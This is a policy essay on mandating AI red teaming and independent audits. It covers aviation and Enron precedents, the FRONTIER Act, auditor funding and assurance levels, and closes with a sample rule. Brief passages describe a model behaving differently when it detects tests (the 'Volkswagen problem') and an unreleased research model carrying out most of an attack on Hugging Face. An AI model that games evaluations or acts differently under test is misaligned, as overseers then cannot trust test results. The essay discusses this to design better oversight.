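Dzakovic had filed a whistleblower complaint soon after the September 2001 attacks, and the Transportation Department's inspector general investigated it. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles such complaints, announced the outcome in March 2003. The inquiry upheld his most important claim, that the agency had grossly mismanaged the red team and so created a substantial and specific danger to the public. It did not uphold his claim that officials had deliberately suppressed the team's findings.

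It is unclear whether acting on the warnings would have prevented the attacks. The hijackers may well have carried short knives that the rules then allowed on board, which even a perfect screener would have let through. The case against the agency holds either way, because its red team had shown that screeners also missed forbidden items.

Congress moved airport screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, two months after the September 11 attacks. Undercover testers from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security have since tried to get forbidden items through its checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96 per cent. The department reassigned the agency's acting head and ordered new training for screeners. In 2017 ABC News reported that screeners had failed around 80 per cent of the tests in another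 round.

The full reports are classified, so both figures come from leaks. The figures do not show that screening improved, because the second round may have used different items or easier methods. The testers also knew how checkpoints worked, so an ordinary criminal would probably have failed more often. But the 2015 leak had consequences within days, whereas years of confidential reports before 2001 achieved little. Publicizing the overall result without revealing the methods seems to have helped.

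AI companies could repeat the aviation agency's mistake even under a strict testing law. The agency's red team was skilled, persistent and independent of the airlines, but the agency still wasted its work. A law requiring AI red teaming would also need to specify who must respond to a finding and by when, as DORA's remediation plans do. AI findings are also harder to act on because a developer may not accept that its model's answer was harmful, whereas nobody disputes that a scanner or its operator failed when a gun gets through.

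### Enron's auditor

US law requires publicly traded companies to have an independent firm audit their accounts. Enron, an energy company, met this requirement by paying Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in December 2001. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case as a warning for AI, saying that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

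Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other services. An auditor who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have put both sums at risk. The consulting work increased the pressure on Andersen, because Enron's managers could have punished the firm by cancelling that work while keeping it on for the legally required audit, and investors would have seen no change.

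The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years. If an auditor takes a senior finance job at a client without waiting a year, the firm can no longer audit that client.

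The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The Board examines a sample of each large firm's audits every year and can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. Most of its funding comes from a compulsory levy on those companies, which cannot choose their inspector or withhold payment after a bad report. But each company still pays its own auditor, so Congress reduced auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit without ending it.

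The Board's inspections still find many inadequate audits. In 46 per cent of the audits it examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The Board picks many audits that look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Most of the accounts may also have been correct, since a careless auditor can approve an honest company's accounts. Even so, without the inspections the public would have had little idea how often auditors fell short.

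An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for fees or access is in a position much like Andersen's. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be too, because each developer would choose its own. Koivula and Tlaie would go further than Sarbanes-Oxley by having developers pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. This would remove the assessors' main reason to please a particular company.

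A mandate would not tell assessors what to look for. A financial auditor can confirm a company's cash with its bank and check the accounts against detailed, established rules. Andersen's approval of Enron's accounts was a scandal because people could point to the rules Enron had broken. No comparable rules define how well a general-purpose model must resist misuse, so two honest assessors with no conflicts of interest could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was safe to release.

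## Whether to compel AI red teaming, and how a rule could be written

In 2023 the NTIA, a US government agency, asked companies, unions and campaigners how to hold AI developers to account. Anthropic wanted the law to require adversarial testing before release, and the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, wanted compulsory audits. OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce preferred voluntary commitments. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (NTIA, 2024) records their answers. OpenAI has since changed its position. In September 2026 it called on Congress to enact mandatory national safety requirements, according to CBS News.

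### The case for compulsion

Companies that grade their own tests, and bear only part of the harm their models might do, have reason to test too little. A voluntary promise does not solve this for long, because the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did.

Competition makes such promises hard to keep. Suppose two developers would each spend four more weeks on testing if the other did the same. Neither wants to delay alone, because the other may launch earlier and win the customers. A law that binds both lets them do the extra testing without that risk. Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that governments need to lead because the companies "probably aren't going to do it" otherwise.

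Third Way, a Washington think tank, wants a single compulsory review for every lab that releases frontier models in the United States. Companies might prefer its reasoning, which is that arbitrary government responses to new models slow innovation and that political decisions could let more dangerous models through.

### The case against it

NTIA reports that in 2023 Databricks, a data and AI company, told the government that "the AI audit ecosystem is not mature enough to support mandatory third-party audits". The Council on Foreign Relations still says that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. A law that set a pass mark today would probably set a bad one, because attack success rates depend heavily on the judge and the number of attempts.

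A law can require red teaming without setting a pass mark. European banks have to undergo simulated attacks that have no pass or fail result. Lawmakers could likewise require AI companies to test their systems, keep records and fix the problems testers find, all of which companies can do with current methods. The shortage of testers is a harder problem. NTIA warned that demand for skilled, strictly independent evaluators could exceed supply, which is a good reason to apply the requirement first to the few largest developers.

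Developers in the FRONTIER Act's top level can afford outside testing. That level covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If testing cost $20 million a year, it would add about 0.6 per cent to the development costs of a company at that threshold. Delay could easily cost more, because a company may lose a month of sales while it waits for a result.

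CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, puts the cost of regulation much higher, estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so legislators can't use it to determine what testing a few frontier models would cost.

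CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel in December that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most, Keith reports. His argument supports one national rule over fifty state ones, and he agreed with the other panellists that AI needs more oversight. The campaign groups Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center also raised concerns about small firms in 2023, writing that systems built mainly on auditing tend to "further empower industry leaders, overburden small businesses" and hinder regulators. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, has warned of "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot.

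A size threshold deals with most of this. Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". But thresholds leave gaps. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, notes that a developer reaches the top level only if its revenue and its spending are both high enough. A research company with nothing to sell yet could spend well over $10 billion and stay below that level. King would include any company that meets either test. He would also let officials lower the computing threshold, which the bill allows them only to raise, in case someone learns to build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

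The Trump administration objects to compulsion itself. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In February the White House told a Republican leader in Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill. The bill, also by a Republican, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but it died in the state Senate. The White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and its September accord relies on companies to police themselves.

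Self-policing costs the government little and can start at once. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part, so a voluntary scheme may miss the models that most need a review.

The president could also veto any new bill. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, finds interest in frontier safety rules in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

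Insurers and large customers might demand audits without any law, as The Decoder suggests. But an essay in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to come before an insurance market could develop, because insurers have no trusted outside evidence about catastrophic AI risk. Customers also care mainly about their own losses. A bank that buys an AI model wants to know whether the model will leak the bank's data, but has much less reason to pay for a test of whether it would help a stranger grow a virus.

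### What to compel

A law could regulate the red team itself, for example by requiring a written charter, letting the team's head report directly to the board and stopping managers from cutting the budget after an unfavorable report. This would have helped the junior testers in *Organization Matters* whose managers told them to stop. But a company could still weaken the team by appointing a timid head or giving it too little computing power. It could also move potentially embarrassing work to a team with another name. OpenAI already distinguishes "expert probing" from red teaming, and a law that covered only red teams might not cover the probing.

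A rule on the testing process would have to specify how long testing lasts, which versions of the model testers attack and what they record. The easiest way to game such a rule is to fill the required time, such as 20 working days, with weak attacks. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Any method written into law would also go out of date. King and Fathom (2026) both praise the FRONTIER Act for leaving methods to the verifiers. A sensible process rule would set the minimum time, the records and the duty to retest, which change slowly, and leave the choice of attacks to people the company doesn't control.

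A third kind of rule would require a result, for example that no more than one in 1,000 attacks gets past a model's biological safeguards. Companies could then find the cheapest way to comply, but that might be to hire worse attackers. They could also train the model on the test questions, or make it refuse every question about biology, making it useless to students and doctors with biology questions.

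Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a related danger, the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them. An AI developer could cheat in the same way. A model might also behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has piloted a partial remedy with Google DeepMind. Three of the company's researchers, quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), say that in the pilot "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Google therefore cannot train a model to pass them, though the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

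The mildest option is to audit the company's own claims, but a company can make such an audit easier to pass by claiming less. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would address this in two ways. Officials would set minimum requirements for every developer's framework, and a large developer that significantly changed its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification. The minimum requirements would do more good, because a company could always justify a weaker promise by pointing to its competitors.

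Whichever duty lawmakers choose, they have to decide whether it applies to a model or to a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for covering large developers instead of particular models or their uses. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company, partly because a model can do harm before it is released. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

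### How much an audit can assure

Two audits can reach the same conclusion even if one auditor only read what the company sent and the other interviewed staff and searched the records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
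| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels rate the strength of an audit's evidence, not the safety of the company. An AAL-2 audit could find good evidence that a company's safeguards are poor, even if an AAL-1 audit had approved them on thin evidence. A company that advertised its "AAL-2 audit" without the conclusion would tell customers very little about its safety.

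The scale can help legislators avoid requiring more than is feasible. They could reasonably require AAL-2 from the largest developers within a few years. If they required AAL-4 now, they would get either no audits or false claims of reaching it. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and trial audits to make the higher levels possible. They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions to lapse when those conditions change. For instance, conclusions about a model's safeguards might lapse when the company gives the model internet access.

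AVERI has an interest in a law that would create demand for audits, and it endorsed the bill that became Illinois's SB 315. According to The Decoder, it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage says those donors want more accountability, but AVERI will still need to show that their money does not influence its judgements.

### The danger that companies look less hard

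Compulsory records could discourage companies from searching for flaws. In a lawsuit, the victim's lawyers can usually demand internal documents. If these show that the red team found a flaw in March and the company launched in April, the lawyers have strong evidence that the company knew about the flaw when it launched. A company that never looked for the flaw can at least claim that it did not know about it. A manager who expects lawsuits may therefore prefer a short test, or ask testers to report their worst findings by telephone rather than in writing.

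The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports to the government from public-records requests. The exemption would keep the reports from journalists and competitors, but would not by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest targeted safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established practice.

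Lawmakers could apply the same idea to findings. If a company recorded a flaw, reported it and repaired it on time, nobody could use the record to prove that the company had been careless. The protection has to exclude flaws left unrepaired, because otherwise a company could reduce its liability by recording flaws without fixing them. Outside testing also helps, since a company can hardly claim ignorance of a flaw that someone else has reported to it.

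### Who tests

The FRONTIER Act would let each of the largest developers choose a licensed verifier. King traces this idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. King expects competition to favour verifiers that are quick, competent and cheap, and expects the risk of losing their licences to keep them rigorous. Fathom thinks competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can.

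Verifiers could become lenient for fear of losing customers, especially because the market is small. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A verifier with two equally valuable clients would lose half its income if one left. Losing its licence is a more remote threat, because officials would first have to discover that it had approved inadequate safeguards. Strict licensing might produce better verifiers, but NTIA warned that it could also leave fewer of them.

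A regulator could instead assign verifiers from the licensed list and replace them every few years. Developers could object to a verifier for stated reasons, such as ties to a competitor, but could not choose their own. The verifier would then have more reason to please the regulator than the company, which would help if the regulator wants thorough tests but would be a problem if it has orders not to upset the industry.

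The government could also do the testing itself. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in November that would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release. The review would take up to 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the NSA review.

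In June, OpenAI proposed a compulsory government evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and assumed that private assessors would do part of the work. The Institute for Security and Technology replied that, with so few labs, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than building an industry of assessors from nothing.

A government institute would need enough staff, but its workload would be manageable. If five developers each submitted three models a year and every review took the full 60 days, the institute would be running two or three reviews at a time. Its funding is less certain. King says the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks Congress should still invest heavily in it. An administration that disliked compulsory testing could also leave the institute without good staff or a director.

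The Council on Foreign Relations suggests giving the evaluations to institutions with a record of serving the public. It would pair an organisation such as RAND, which has long experience of classified security research, with one such as CDT, which understands civil rights. This would bring in expertise that the NSA lacks, though someone would still have to choose and pay the institutions.

A company still needs its own red team under any of these arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, because a company's staff know its systems best. The Forum speaks for developers, but it is right about this, because an outsider who arrives four weeks before launch cannot repair a basic design that an internal team could have questioned a year earlier.

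### Who pays

Having a company pay its auditor directly is simple, but it gives the company a way to pressure the auditor. The FRONTIER Act's ban on tying an annual auditor's fee to the result would prevent the crudest form of that pressure, though the company could still hire a different auditor the following year.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, so that developers would no longer choose or pay their own assessors. Each leading developer would contribute, for instance, 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their figures, that came to between $10 million and $50 million for each of the top companies, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. A non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

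Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the first members together and provide the initial funding. That would be quick, but a company could leave a voluntary fund after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent this.

The levy should also use a base other than capital spending, which may be low for a developer that rents its computers, even if it trains very large models. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI development spending would work better, because it covers the money however the company records it.

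### What follows a bad result

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for bypassing a biological safeguard. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the trade group NetChoice, which fears that audits could also expose trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let companies require annual auditors to work on site and would let them restrict copying and note-taking. It would allow redactions from the public version of a verifier's report, but each would need a description and a justification. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review it within 30 days.

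That would be better than Anthropic's current arrangement, in which METR can complain about a redaction but nobody can overrule it. However, the bill gives the verifier no right to request a review, although the verifier would know best what the public was missing. A law should also override any nondisclosure agreement that stops testers from telling the regulator what they found.

Publication may embarrass a company without making it repair anything. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now runs CDT's AI Governance Lab, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She also points to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, made a similar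 complaint at a 2024 workshop summarised by Freedom to Tinker. She said that auditors lack protection from retaliation and that the companies they audit face little accountability.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could face fines for not replying to its verifier's recommendations or for lying to the government about its plans. But the bill's verification rules set no fine for a company that truthfully replies that it will do nothing. The verifier could record its disapproval, and the Secretary of Commerce could intervene only if catastrophe was imminent. Fathom wants the government to have tools for closing such gaps earlier, and Trahan's revised outline would let officials order corrections.

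Lawmakers disagree most about delaying releases. Under OpenAI's June proposal, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could again proceed if the government did not finish in time.

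Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would keep covered models off the market until an independent audit confirmed that they met the required safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). Her version is the hardest to evade, but a shortage of auditors could delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

Fines need to grow with the company. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day is a serious threat to a developer that barely reaches the top level, since $5 billion in three years is about $4.6 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the same fine as a minor expense. Setting fines as a percentage of revenue, as the EU's AI Act does, avoids this problem.

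Auditors should also face consequences for bad audits. ForHumanity, a charity that works on AI audits, told NTIA that certified auditors should be liable for "false assurance of compliance". The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence. Its limits on lawsuits against verifiers have some justification, because few firms would take the work if one mistake could cost them billions. Limited liability with compulsory insurance would be a reasonable compromise, and the EU already makes bank testers carry insurance.

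### What testing cannot decide

If a red team shows that a model helps a novice with three steps of a dangerous experiment, legislators still have to judge whether the model's help to thousands of honest biologists justifies that risk. Better testing won't settle that question, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about it.

*Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) shows how value judgements enter the test when somebody decides which harms to look for, who does the looking and what counts as a successful attack. A chatbot may appear not to discriminate only because nobody told the red team to check. For a health care chatbot, engineers from a competitor and advocates for poorly served patients would look for different faults. If companies make all these choices, they become "the gatekeepers to the means of their accountability". Fazelpour and colleagues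 want companies to explain the choices and the public to have democratic input into at least some of them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each private verifier would make one of the largest of these judgements: whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The Act also leaves out harms that are serious but not catastrophic. CDT has warned that industry proposals have the same narrow focus and may miss harms to civil rights. Raji would go beyond testing and prohibit some uses of AI. For example, a government that did not want AI to decide who gets bail could ban that use without waiting for a red team's report.

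### A sample rule

A rule for large developers could read as follows.

1. This rule applies to any company that has trained a frontier model and, in the past three years, has either earned more than $5 billion or spent more than $10 billion on AI development.
2. The company must keep a red team with a written charter. The team's head reports to independent directors, and only they may dismiss the head or cut the team's budget. Managers may correct factual errors in the team's reports but may not remove findings.
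3. After public consultation, the regulator publishes a list of harms that every company must test for, and defines which findings are severe. It reviews the list every year. Testers may look for other harms too.
4. Before the company releases a new model, or lets staff use it with tools that can reach outside systems, the red team and a team of outside testers must each attack it for at least 20 working days. The teams work separately and record every attempt. They stop the test if the model leaves the agreed environment.
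5. The regulator chooses the outside testers from a licensed list and replaces them after three years. A compulsory levy on the companies covered by this rule pays for the work.
6. Both teams send every severe finding to the company's directors and the regulator within three days.
7. The company may not release or use the model in these ways until the outside testers confirm that it has repaired every severe finding, or the regulator accepts its written reasons for going ahead. The regulator has 30 days to decide. If it fails to decide, the company may ask a court to do so.
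8. Within 30 days of release, the company publishes what each team tested, for how long and with how many attempts, and what it did about each severe finding. It may remove details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. The outside testers may ask the regulator to restore them.
9. Nobody may use a finding to prove carelessness by a company that reported and repaired it on time. A company that hid or ignored a finding has no such protection.
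10. A company that breaks this rule pays up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. Testers who knowingly hide a finding pay a fine and lose their licence.

The rule sets no pass mark for critics who think the methods are immature to object to, but they could fairly object to the word "severe". The regulator might define a severe biological finding as an answer that would get a novice past a step they could not otherwise complete, and two virologists could still disagree about whether a particular answer qualifies. The rule lets the outside testers, and then the regulator, decide such cases, but it cannot guarantee that they will be right.

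Companies would complain about delay. The two teams can work at the same time, so testing takes four weeks, or about a quarter of the 110 days that typically separate major models. A company could finish the rest of the product in the meantime, but if it changed the model much, the testers would be attacking an old version. Minor updates would need a shorter test, which would give companies a reason to call a new model a minor update. The regulator would have to define what counts as a minor update and check how companies applied the definition.

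Under the rule, a company could still neglect its own red team and leave the work to the outsiders, but the neglect would be visible. If the outside testers found 20 severe flaws and the red team had found two of them, the directors and the regulator would both know.

An administration opposed to the rule could appoint a weak regulator, who could choose weak testers. The levy would protect the testers' funding, and a missed deadline by the regulator would not allow the company to launch with an unrepaired severe finding. Neither measure would help if the testers found nothing. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. Such a body could plant known flaws in test models and publish how many each testing firm found, which would make it harder for the regulator to keep choosing the worst firms.

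The rule also has limited reach. It could bind a foreign company that sells its model in the United States, but it could not recall a model already downloaded from abroad. American developers would say that the rule slows them down while leaving such models unregulated, and they would be partly right. The rule would still cover the companies with the most money to spend on new models, and would stop them from releasing a model with a severe flaw that their own testers had found.
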